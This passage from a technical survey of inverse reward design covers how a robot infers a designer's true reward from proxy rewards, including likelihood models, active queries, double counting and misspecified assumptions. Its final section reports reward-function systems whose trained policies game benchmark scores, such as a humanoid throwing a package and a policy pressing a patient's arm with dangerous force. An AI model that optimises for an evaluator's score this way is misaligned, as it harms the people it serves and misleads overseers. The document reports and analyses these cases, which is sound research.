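Joint design needs a different likelihood, because the designer makes only one choice. There are two candidates in the literature. For their joint baseline, Ratner and colleagues multiply the likelihoods of the same proxy in each environment, as if Alice had written it afresh each time. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, add up the proxy's true reward over the environments, take the exponential of the total, and normalize once:

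$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi_i)}{\tilde Z_i(w)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\exp\left(\beta\sum_i w^\top\tilde\phi_i\right)}{\sum_v \exp\left(\beta\sum_i w^\top\phi_{v,i}\right)},$$

where $\phi_{v,i}$ stands for the counts that proxy $v$ produces in environment $i$. The numerators are equal, so the two models differ only in their constants.

The simplest case has two identical copies of the two-route map. Alice writes one long-route proxy for both, and $\beta = 1$. Candidate T has weights (−1, −6, 0), which give the long route an advantage of eight points:

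| Candidate | One map | Two maps, product | Two maps, single choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.881 | 0.776 | 0.982 |
| T | 0.9997 | 0.999 | nearly 1 |
| S | 0.119 | 0.014 | 0.018 |

The product is the probability that a designer who chooses a proxy independently for each map writes the long-route proxy both times. For P this is 0.881², or 0.776. The designer would write the short-route proxy twice with probability 0.014, and a different proxy for each map with probability 0.21. But Alice had to use the same proxy for both maps, so we leave out the cases where the two choices differ. The long-route proxy's share of the remaining probability is 0.776/0.790 = 0.982, which is the single-choice answer.

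In general, dividing the product by its sum over all proxies gives He and Dragan's formula, because the separate constants don't depend on the proxy and cancel. Ratner and colleagues write their formula with a proportionality sign, so it is compatible with either model. They say they approximate it much as they do the likelihood for separate designs, which suggests separate constants.

Both models give odds of about 55 to one for P over S. But with ten copies of the map, the product gives odds of about 3.5 to one for T over P, while the single-choice model gives almost exactly one to one. In the product, Alice's consistency is evidence of a strong preference, since a designer who hates grass would rarely write different proxies for the two maps. Extra copies therefore act like extra decisions in the product and like a larger $\beta$ in the single-choice model. The effect of $\beta$ differs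 between the exact model and MaxEnt-Z in much the same way.

The product can also go wrong when one proxy has to serve conflicting purposes. Suppose Alice's robot can't distinguish gravel from grass, so she can only penalize all rough ground or ignore it. On one map the shortcut crosses gravel, and she prefers the shortcut by two points. On another the shortcut crosses grass, and she prefers the detour by three. Penalizing rough ground is better by one point overall, so she does that.

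The single-choice model gives her proxy a probability of 0.73 under her true reward and 0.5 under complete indifference. The product gives it 0.119 × 0.953 = 0.11 under her true reward and 0.25 under indifference. A robot that uses the product therefore concludes that she probably doesn't care which way it goes, even though she chose the proxy as a compromise.

When Alice writes one reward for all the environments, the single-choice model describes her choice better. But it is harder to approximate by sampling, because differences in reward add up across environments. A gap of two points on one map becomes a gap of 20 on ten copies of that map, and a constant estimated by sampling is unreliable with gaps that large unless the sample includes each candidate's best behaviour.

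He and Dragan switch between models. Their earlier workshop paper, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2020), introduces the summed score but then writes the posterior as a product with a separate constant for each environment, although applying Bayes' rule to the summed score would give a single constant. The 2021 paper uses the summed score in its main text and a product in an appendix on adding new features.

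A third possibility is that designers don't become more careful as environments are added. When He and Dragan simulated designers with the summed score, the proxies quickly became almost perfect as the number of environments grew. To keep the proxies noisy, they divided $\beta$ by the number of environments, which is equivalent to scoring a proxy by its average reward across environments. For two copies of the map, the average gives P a likelihood of 0.881, the same as for one.

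### Choosing from a short list

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann and colleagues collect several observations in a single environment by having the designer pick the best proxy from each of a series of short lists. The normalizing constant is then an exact sum over the list, so a list of five needs only five stored plans. Multiplying the likelihoods is reasonable because the designer makes a new choice each time.

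A short list can also reveal preferences that a finished reward does not. In the flight example, Alice's proxy led the assistant to the $7 nonstop flight, and she never noticed that her proxy left out overnight flights. Suppose there are two more nonstop flights, a $9 overnight one and a $10 daytime one. Alice would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight, so the overnight flight is as bad for her as a $12 daytime flight. Both new flights are worse than the $7 flight whether or not she minds flying at night.

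With one proxy per flight and $\beta = 1$, a designer chooses the $7 flight from all four with probability 0.93 if she minds overnight flights and 0.83 if she doesn't, a likelihood ratio of only 1.12. If the list contains just the two new flights, she chooses the daytime one with probability 0.88 if she minds and 0.27 if she doesn't, which raises the ratio to 3.3. If the designer were perfect, we could tell whether she minds overnight flights from her choice between the two, but not from her choice among all four.

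The robot has to find such lists without knowing the answer. Mindermann and colleagues choose the list with the largest *mutual information* between the designer's answer and the true reward:

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\right].$$

$H$ is the entropy, so the first term is large when the robot can't predict the answer. The second term subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the robot knew the true reward. Without it, the robot might offer two proxies that lead to the same flight. Both answers would then be equally likely, giving the maximum entropy of one bit, but neither would reveal anything about the true reward. If the robot thinks it equally likely that Alice does or doesn't mind overnight flights, the two-flight list is expected to provide 0.30 bits of information and the four-flight list only 0.04.

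A pool of 100 proxies contains about 75 million possible lists of five, and checking them all would take too long. Mindermann and colleagues instead build the list one proxy at a time, adding whichever helps most. This requires about 500 checks and compared well with random searches that made many more. The comparison with the one-shot method used the smaller space of 10,000 rewards.

"Active Inverse Reward Design" also tests *feature queries*, in which the designer adjusts one to three weights while the others stay fixed. These let the robot ask about many rewards at once without making the designer read a long list.

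Large queries, including the full one-shot choice, did better at first because one good answer rules out many candidate rewards, but short lists later reached much lower regret in new environments. Actively selecting queries often recovered the true reward completely, and feature queries worked well even when only one weight was adjustable. When the true reward was nonlinear, inference that assumed a linear reward produced high confidence but poor performance.

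The simulated designers had the same $\beta$ that the robot assumed. The simulations also assumed that people choose from long lists as accurately as from short ones, which Mindermann and colleagues call unrealistic. If people are less accurate with long lists, the experiments understate how well short lists perform relative to long ones.

A short list can't reveal anything about terrain missing from the training environment. *Risk Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, a personal project built on the same code, instead asked each question in several environments. It came close to optimal performance after about 30 updates, while the original method in one environment needed about 50. This is weak evidence because the answers were again simulated and the only report is a forum post, but it fits the argument about untested directions.

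### Choosing the next environment

He and Dragan have the robot propose the environment in which a new proxy should reveal most about the true reward. The designer then writes a proxy either for that environment alone or for all the environments so far. The method builds on the usual engineering practice of writing a reward, finding an environment where it fails, and revising it, repeatedly.

The robot represents its belief with a *particle filter*, a collection of candidate rewards that it updates with each new proxy:

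1. Draw a set of candidates from the current belief.
2. Give each candidate a weight equal to the likelihood of the new proxy.
3. Draw a new set, choosing candidates in proportion to their weights.

With 500 candidates and 64 possible environments, each proposal requires 32,000 plans. He and Dragan's planner could compute about 158 trajectories per second in batches, and each proposal took four minutes. To predict how informative an environment would be, they assumed that the designer would write the true reward there, so they did not have to simulate a range of imperfect proxies.

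They estimate the normalizing constant with Sample-Z, but for the extra term they use the behaviour of the designer's proxy instead of planning with each candidate. This keeps the estimated likelihood from exceeding one but loses the main benefit of the extra term. In the earlier example where all five sampled proxies led to the long route, the original term raised the odds of P over S from 1 to 2.1. Their version adds a sixth copy of the long route and leaves the odds at 1.

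In the test task, a car on a simplified motorway had to merge into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, such as speed and distance from other vehicles. He and Dragan compared the environments their method chose with random ones and with the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, their method led to lower regret than either alternative, and the posterior mean did better than the designer's latest proxy ($p < 0.05$). Some of the most useful environments looked easy, including a nearly empty road where the current reward made the car crash.

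The simulated designers had a $\beta$ of 0.1 divided by the number of environments, while the robot assumed a $\beta$ of 1. For a reward written for ten environments, the robot therefore overestimated $\beta$ by a factor of 100, and overestimating $\beta$ is usually more harmful than underestimating it. The comparison between the three ways of choosing environments is still fair because all three used the same inference, but it gives little evidence about whether the posterior had the right width.

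He and Dragan also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so the researchers counted violations such as collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the proposed environments led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also judged the car's behaviour to be worse in these environments than in the crowded ones, so the method was better at finding cases where the current reward failed. In several of the proposed environments, the car narrowly avoided a collision, which would not have counted as a violation.

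Researchers still choose environments for this purpose. *CRED* (2026) searches for environments in which a person's comparison of two trajectories would be most informative. People give it these comparisons instead of writing rewards.

### Counting the same decision more than once

When the designer revises one reward for a growing set of environments, He and Dragan multiply the current belief by the likelihood of each new version, assuming that each version is independent of the earlier ones. But the sets overlap, so the first environment is counted again with every revision. After ten versions, each covering one more environment than the last, the likelihoods contain 55 environment scores for only ten environments.

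Suppose Alice writes a long-route proxy for the two-route map. The robot then proposes two more maps, one after the other, on which every available proxy produces the same behaviour. She sees nothing wrong and leaves her proxy unchanged. The new maps provide no evidence, but the robot has counted her choice on the first map three times. Its odds of P over S rise from 7.4 to 403, and with equal priors for P, Q and S, the probability of S falls from 6.3% to 0.12%. If her first choice was a mistake, the robot becomes more confident in what it inferred from that mistake each time she leaves the proxy unchanged.

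The workshop version of the paper avoids this, perhaps unintentionally. Its formula starts from the original prior each time and uses only the latest proxy, so each environment counts once. But it discards the earlier proxies, which may contain evidence of their own if Alice reconsidered her choice.

In principle, the robot should use the probability of each version *given the previous ones*. Ratner and colleagues write the posterior in this form before they assume independence. Using it requires a model of how people revise rewards. Suppose, for example, that Alice keeps her last proxy without thinking half of the time and otherwise chooses afresh. The probability that she writes the long-route proxy again for a second copy of the map is then 0.94 under P and 0.56 under S. If she does, the second proxy multiplies the odds of P over S by 1.7 instead of 7.4, and the total is 12 instead of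 55.

Writing a proxy for only the new environment removes the overlap between sets, but it doesn't make the proxies independent. An engineer who opens the next environment will probably start from the weights that worked in the last one. Any oversight in those weights can then appear in every proxy, and the robot will count the same error several times as if it were independent evidence.

### Proxies that contradict each other

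Multiplying likelihoods can fail when the sources disagree. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider two rewards, at least one of which is based on a wrong model of the person. Every candidate reward then has a low likelihood under at least one source, and normalizing the product can produce a nonsensical posterior.

One of their examples has four flights, which cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours. Alice says that she wants the shortest flight, but her past choices suggest that she wants the cheapest. If we treat these as two proxies, one leading to the $9 flight and one to the $1 flight, we can apply the designer likelihood with one proxy per flight and $\beta = 1$. A candidate reward with weights of −1 on both dollars and hours has a likelihood of 0.001, because it favours the $2 flight. A candidate that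 is indifferent to both has a likelihood of 0.06. A candidate with weights of +1 on both has the highest likelihood of the three, 0.21, because the $1 and $9 flights have the highest totals of dollars and hours. Unless the prior rules this out, the robot infers that Alice enjoys expensive, long flights.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose *Multitask Inverse Reward Design* for such conflicts. The robot simulates trajectories from both rewards in random proportions and runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the mixture. Repeating this gives a distribution over rewards that lead to behaviour between what the two originals produce. They prove that planning with any reward in the distribution earns at least as much true reward as planning with the worse original.

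The guarantee concerns only behaviour, so the inferred weights can still be strange. On the four flights, a mixture of the two extremes never includes the $2 or $6 flight, so the method has to favour rewards that avoid these compromises. A variant also includes rewards that take each weight from either source. One of these has weights of −1 on both dollars and hours, so the $2 flight is included again.

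The broader variant makes the robot more cautious. In a small cooking simulation, both rewards mildly favoured pasta, but one strongly favoured cake and the other toast. Under the basic method, the robot turned its flour into dough, which could be made into cake or toast but not pasta. With the broader variant, it kept the flour.

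## What the model assumes about designers, and what happens when it is wrong

The designer likelihood is a theory of how people write reward functions. Apart from the value of β, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build it on five premises:

- The robot knows which environment the designer had in mind.
- It knows which proxies the designer could have written.
- It knows which planner the designer expected to run the proxy.
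- The designer's errors are independent, and they become rarer as they cost more.
- The prior gives some probability to the true reward, or to something close to it.

### The environment the designer had in mind

Written records often describe the environment incompletely. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Only one thoroughly described its reward function, its time steps, the conditions that end a task and how much less later rewards count. The researchers had to write to the other nine teams for details. Even a complete record of the environments in the software doesn't show which environments the designer thought about.

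Suppose Alice's software contains two maps. One is the two-route map with grass, and on the other the short route crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava. Alice thinks only about the grass map. She fixes the dirt weight at −1 and chooses a grass weight of −1 or −3 and a lava weight of 0 or −10, so she has four possible proxies. She chooses −3 for grass. With a hard planner, β = 1 and equal priors for P, Q and S, the probability of Q, the only candidate that penalizes lava, depends on the map the robot thinks she used:

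| Map the robot assumes | Probability of Q if she wrote 0 for lava | Probability of Q if she wrote −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Grass map | 47% | 47% |
| Lava map | 0.1% | 97% |
| Either, with equal probability | 23% | 64% |

If Alice forgot about lava but the robot assumes she designed her reward for the map with lava, it treats her oversight as deliberate and becomes almost certain that lava is safe. This can lead to the same accident that inverse reward design was meant to prevent.

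The mushroom simulations by Sumers and colleagues failed in a similar way when a novice thought a short-sighted guide was planning for many future patches. Their remedy was to treat the guide's horizon $H$ (the number of patches the guide has in mind) as unknown and sum over its possible values. For a guide's utterance $u$, this gives

$$P(w \mid u) \propto P(w)\sum_H P(H)\,P(u \mid w, H).$$

For proxy rewards, the sum would run over possible training environments, as in the last row of the table. A robot that is unsure which map Alice used still assigns a 23% probability to lava being harmful, which is enough for a cautious planner to avoid it.

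Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, tested the idea with 99 people. Each participant advised 28 tourists, who would each visit one mushroom patch that the participant could see and zero, one or three that nobody had seen. The researchers gave the resulting 2,772 instructions and descriptions to simulated listeners and measured their average reward in future patches. A listener that took the advice literally earned 0.79. Two that assumed a fixed horizon (the number of patches to visit) earned 0.83 and 0.91, one given the real horizon earned 0.93, and one that inferred it earned 0.94.

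The difference between the last two is small but statistically significant. The researchers suggest that participants didn't perfectly follow the theory even when the experiment fixed their horizon. Similarly, an engineer may not design for exactly the recorded environment, so a robot might do better to stay a little unsure about the environment even when the record is complete.

The right-hand column of the table shows a different weakness. If Alice writes a penalty for lava although her training map has none, she is probably warning the robot. The designer likelihood doesn't account for this warning because the penalty doesn't change the robot's behaviour in training. Sumers and colleagues point out that speakers can warn about hazards that aren't present, such as poisonous mushrooms, and they score an utterance partly by the reward it leads to in future patches. Adding future environments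 to the designer's score would let the robot learn from Alice's warning, but the robot would then also treat the absence of a warning as evidence that lava is safe.

### The proxies the designer could have written

A robot can also be wrong about the options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. They never noticed the cheaper packet, which contained more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

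Alice's failure to think of lava is a mistake of this kind, but here it does no harm. Suppose she considered only proxies with a lava weight of zero, while the robot assumes she could have given each of them any of ten lava weights. No training route crosses lava, so all ten versions of a proxy produce the same behaviour. Every term of $\tilde Z$ then appears ten times, and the factor of ten cancels.

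The mistake matters when the missing proxies would have changed the robot's behaviour in training. Suppose Alice's true reward is S, so she wants the robot to take the short route across the grass. Her company's software only accepts grass penalties of 3 or more, and every proxy she can write sends the robot the long way. Her choice therefore gives no evidence about her true reward, and the probability of S should stay at one third. If the robot's model assumes she could have written a proxy for either route, the robot lowers that probability to 6%.

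Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in simulations on four grids with lava. The simulated people gave the best demonstration on their own list, and the robot assumed a different list. Regret is the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right list, so it can be negative. Each row below averages 24 cases:

| Best option is on | Robot's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
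| Both lists | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Both lists | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Both lists | Does both | −0.001 |
| Robot's list only | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.228 |
| Robot's list only | Adds some and leaves out others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes made no difference. The mean was high in the last row because of a few very large regrets, the largest being 24.7. In the worst cases, the person chose the worst option on the robot's list. The robot then inferred the opposite of what the person wanted, for instance that they wanted to take a long path through as much lava as possible.

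The first two means are equal and opposite because swapping the two lists in a case from one row produces a case for the other. Freedman and colleagues prove more generally that the expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and each pair of lists is equally likely to occur in either order.

They suggest that the robot should err on the side of a long list. The average benefit in the second row is too small to support this by itself, given the standard deviation of 0.49. A better reason is that a long list is more likely to include something worse than the person's choice. For proxy rewards, however, lengthening the list can change the share of proxies that lead to each route. In the earlier example, widening the range of grass weights nearly erased the evidence from Alice's proxy. The experiments used demonstrations, so they don't show how serious this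 problem is.

If Alice writes a proxy that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can at least detect that its model is wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on some safe behaviour.

The number of proxies for each route would matter less if people treated similar options as one. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) found some evidence that they do in *LESS is More*. One group of participants chose between two equally short paths around an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 people had two additional paths on the right, similar to the original right-hand path, and 41% still went left. Given the first group's choices, the exponential rule predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, which differs significantly from the observed 41%.

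Bobu and colleagues propose a rule called LESS, which divides each option's exponential by a measure of how many other options are similar to it. LESS predicted that 47.5% would still go left. The result didn't differ significantly from this prediction either, but a group of 37 is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

With a hard planner, we could apply the same idea to proxy rewards by dividing by $n_v$, the number of proxies that produce the same feature counts as $v$:

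$$P(v \mid w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_v)}{n_v}.$$

Each route then counts once in the normalizing constant. On the two-route map at β = 1, the odds of P over S are 7.4 to 1 no matter how many proxies lead to each route.

Engineers may not choose this way, though. The participants saw all the paths side by side and could tell which were alike, whereas Alice can't tell that grass weights of −2.1 and −50 produce the same route until she tries both. If she searches by trial and error, she is also more likely to come across a behaviour that many weights produce, so the number of proxies that produce each behaviour may affect what she writes.

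### The planner the designer expected

The robot uses its model of the planner to compute the feature counts of Alice's proxy and of every alternative. If the model is wrong, all of these counts can be wrong.

Suppose Alice tests her proxies with a short-sighted planner that crosses the grass unless the penalty is more than 5. She can give grass a weight of −1, −3 or −6. She chooses −3, watches the robot take the short route and is satisfied. The feature counts for that route are two squares of dirt and two of grass. But the robot assumes a hard planner that sees the whole map, so for the same proxy it computes six squares of dirt and none of grass.

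The mistake reverses the inference. With the planner Alice used, two of her three proxies lead across the grass, and her choice of one of those two is evidence for S over P by 4.4 to one. The robot assumes a planner with which two of the three lead the long way round, so it treats her choice as evidence for P over S by the same ratio. With β = 1 and equal priors for P, Q and S, the robot gives S a probability of 10% when it should give 69%.

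Designers often have good reason to write rewards for a particular learner. The simulated creature in Singh and colleagues' experiment did better with a penalty for thirst, although thirst did not directly affect its fitness. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, note that the true measure of performance is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise. This gives the learner little feedback, so engineers often replace it with a reward that is easier to learn from. They might add a bonus for each step towards the target, which helps a slow learner but doesn't mean they value the steps themselves.

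A partial remedy is to record the behaviour that Alice saw and use its feature counts for $\tilde\phi$. This corrects the numerator of the likelihood, but $\tilde Z$ still depends on the behaviour the planner would have produced from the proxies she didn't write. To compute $\tilde Z$ properly, the robot would have to rerun Alice's training procedure for every sampled proxy. If the robot doesn't know which planner she used, it can average over several, as with unknown environments.

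### Independent errors that become rarer as they cost more

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is relatively simple. It implicitly assumes, for example, that errors are independent and follow the same distribution. They leave systematic errors and experiments with people to future work.

Later evidence suggests that engineers don't pick rewards in a single noisy choice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* draws on accounts of the design process from the teams behind eight publications. All eight teams had written a linear reward and revised it by trial and error until the learned behaviour satisfied them. Booth and colleagues observed experts designing rewards in a controlled study and found signs of overfitting, where a reward suits the conditions it was tuned for better than others. Inverse reward design allows for overfitting to the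 training environment, but if Alice has fitted her reward to the quirks of one learning algorithm, the robot also needs to know that algorithm.

Booth and colleagues also found that the experts typically judged how good each action was in each situation, while reinforcement learning maximizes the total reward over the whole task. This finding is harder to reconcile with the model. Suppose Alice gives dirt a weight of +1 because the robot should be on dirt. If the robot has time to cross 20 squares of dirt before it reaches the target, it will circle to collect all 20 rewards, even though the long route crosses only six squares.

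If P is Alice's true reward, this behaviour earns her 14 points less than the long route. At β = 1, the model therefore makes this proxy $e^{14}$ (about 1.2 million) times less likely than one that leads to the long route. If the prior includes a candidate that rewards dirt, the robot will conclude that Alice likes dirt. She would probably notice a robot going in circles, but a similar mistake would be harder to spot in a complicated task.

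The exponential rule has this problem with any serious error that people make fairly often. A simple fix is to assume that designers sometimes choose at random. On the two-route map with β = 5, a short-route proxy favours S over P by 22,000 to one. If the robot assumes that Alice picks at random 1% of the time, the odds fall to about 200 to one. This prevents a single slip from almost ruling out her true reward, but it doesn't correct for errors that always go in the same direction. Such errors mislead the robot more when it combines several designs, because it counts the same oversight each time.

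People may also care about more than the behaviour their words lead to. In Sumers and colleagues' mushroom experiment, an exaggerated description sometimes led to better choices than an accurate one, yet participants regularly chose the accurate one. The designer likelihood assumes that designers care only about the behaviour their rewards lead to. With a soft planner, this implies that they exaggerate their penalties, so the robot infers a milder dislike from a written grass weight of −3. If Alice writes down what she believes, this inference is wrong. MaxEnt-Z may describe her better than the exact model does, because its likelihood peaks at the weights she wrote.

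A direct test of the likelihood would compare how often people write each proxy with the probability the likelihood gives it. Ratner and colleagues asked people to write rewards, but they measured how well the resulting robots performed, not how often people wrote each proxy. The mushroom study came closer to a direct test. The researchers tried values of β from 1 to 10 for their model of the speaker and chose 3, which worked best for the listeners that knew or inferred the horizon. They fitted this value to instructions and descriptions, so it may not apply to reward functions.

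### A prior that includes the true reward

Bayes' rule gives no probability to a reward that the prior excludes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that inverse reward design is unlikely to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their example is a version of Lavaland that describes terrain by its colour values, where a weighted sum of red, green and blue probably couldn't represent what the designer wants.

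We can see why from the colours in the paper's pictures, where the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. A screen makes yellow by adding full red to full green. In a linear reward, the target is therefore worth exactly as much as lava and grass together, so

$$r(\text{lava}) = r(\text{target}) - r(\text{grass}).$$

Any linear reward that is higher for the target than for grass must give lava a positive value. If the target is worth 20 and grass −3, lava is worth 23, more than the target. Planning for the worst case doesn't help, because every plausible candidate wrongly gives lava a positive value. Alice's proxy doesn't reveal the error either, since the robot behaves well on a map without lava.

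With more features, or features that interact, the candidate rewards can include one that penalizes lava. Mindermann and colleagues inferred true rewards with hundreds of interaction terms this way. But a larger set of candidates usually has more directions that are untested on the training map, so a cautious robot will avoid more things. This is an improvement for lava, because the robot becomes uncertain about it rather than being confident and wrong.

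### Learning the error model as well

People's errors are hard to specify in advance. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied in 2018 whether a robot could learn them along with the reward, and proved several impossibility theorems. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) summarizes the result for a learner that infers both from a single stream of behaviour. Even if the learner prefers the simplest overall combination of reward and error model, some combinations that get the person's values badly wrong will always be available to it.

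The designer likelihood makes this easy to see, because it depends only on the product of β and the true weights. Here are three explanations of Alice's long-route proxy:

- She has the weights of P, (−1, −3, 0), and a β of 1, so she usually picks the better proxy.
- She has the opposite weights, (+1, +3, 0), and a β of −1, so she usually picks the worse proxy.
- She writes this proxy whatever she wants.

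Every possible proxy has the same probability under the explanation with P as under the one with its opposite, so observing more proxies couldn't distinguish them. The third explanation fits her proxy even better because it gives that proxy a probability of one. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Reversing the signs adds almost no complexity, and the third explanation is simpler still because it doesn't need a reward.

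Inverse reward design avoids the problem by assuming that β is positive. The assumption is sensible, but it comes from the people who build the robot, and Alice's proxy can't confirm it. Other evidence can help. Ghosal and colleagues, for example, fit β using feedback on known rewards. Skalse and Abate cite another attempt to learn a person's reward and how they act on it in separate steps, but that attempt, by Shah and colleagues in 2019, ran into significant practical difficulties.

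No error model will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small mistake in the model changes the inferred reward. For inverse reinforcement learning, Skalse and Abate derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far people's behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes faulty. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

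Their results concern people's actions, so they don't carry over directly to written rewards, but an example shows the same danger. Suppose many designers share a true reward under which the long route is better by 20 points, and each accidentally writes the wrong proxy once in a thousand times. The long-route proxy then appears 99.9% of the time. Under the exponential rule with β = 1, this frequency implies an advantage of only $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$ points. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the model's prediction of behaviour therefore leads to an error of about 13 points in its estimate of the reward.

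If the long route were better by only two points, the same accidents would change the estimate by less than 0.01. Rare accidents affect the estimate much more when the preference is strong, because the model then assigns errors almost no probability. A robot should therefore be especially careful when it infers the strength of a designer's preference from how rarely designers make mistakes.

### Rewards written by language models

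Language models now write reward functions too, usually through a procedure called *iterative reward design*, which shares the abbreviation IRD with inverse reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the basic loop. A language model proposes rewards from a task description, a learning algorithm trains a robot on each one, and an evaluator scores the results. The language model then revises one or more of the best rewards.

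In some ways, the designer likelihood fits these systems better than it fits Alice. Alice's robot has to guess the environment, the learning algorithm and the candidate rewards, but these systems can log all three. In one run of a system called Eureka, the language model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. The best led to success in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. A robot with the log from this run would know which alternatives the system rejected and how each performed. Most of the rewards are also weighted sums, and the paper suggests that later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients.

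The system chooses between rewards by the evaluator's score, which may not match what people want. Eureka keeps the reward with the highest benchmark score, so a robot that applied inverse reward design to Eureka's choice would learn what the benchmark measures. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested Eureka on a task in which a simulated humanoid had to push a package gently to a target. Eureka's reward led the humanoid to throw the package, which still counted as a success. A robot using inverse reward design would infer from this reward that throwing is acceptable.

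Lee and colleagues' own system uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to watch the trained robot and explain what went wrong. Its rewards led to behaviour that followed the instructions more closely. This improves the evaluator, but the system still relies on the evaluator's judgement to choose rewards.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found similar problems with benchmark scores. In one set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available benchmark reward, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. Another policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The only raters were two of the paper's authors, but few people would dispute that pressing this hard was unacceptable.

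Errors in these systems are unlikely to be independent. In Lee and colleagues' system, the same language model writes every candidate reward, four or eight in each of five rounds. Each later round revises the best reward from the round before, so an oversight in the first round can survive to the last. Some systems also save time by starting each training run from a previously trained policy. The robot's behaviour then depends on previous rewards as well as the current one, whereas the designer likelihood assumes that it depends only on the current reward and the environment.

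Language models could still make the designer likelihood easier to test. Repeatedly asking one for a reward function, without telling it how earlier ones performed, would show the distribution of proxies it writes. The robot has to guess this distribution when the designer is human.

Researchers could also estimate β from the rewards that the models revise. The benchmark experiments in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* give the language model a description of the task but withhold the benchmark's own reward, so the model can't copy it. Treating the withheld reward as the true one, researchers could find the β that best explains which rewards the model writes. The estimate would describe how well the model serves the benchmark, which can differ from how well it serves people, as the humanoid and the patient's arm show.
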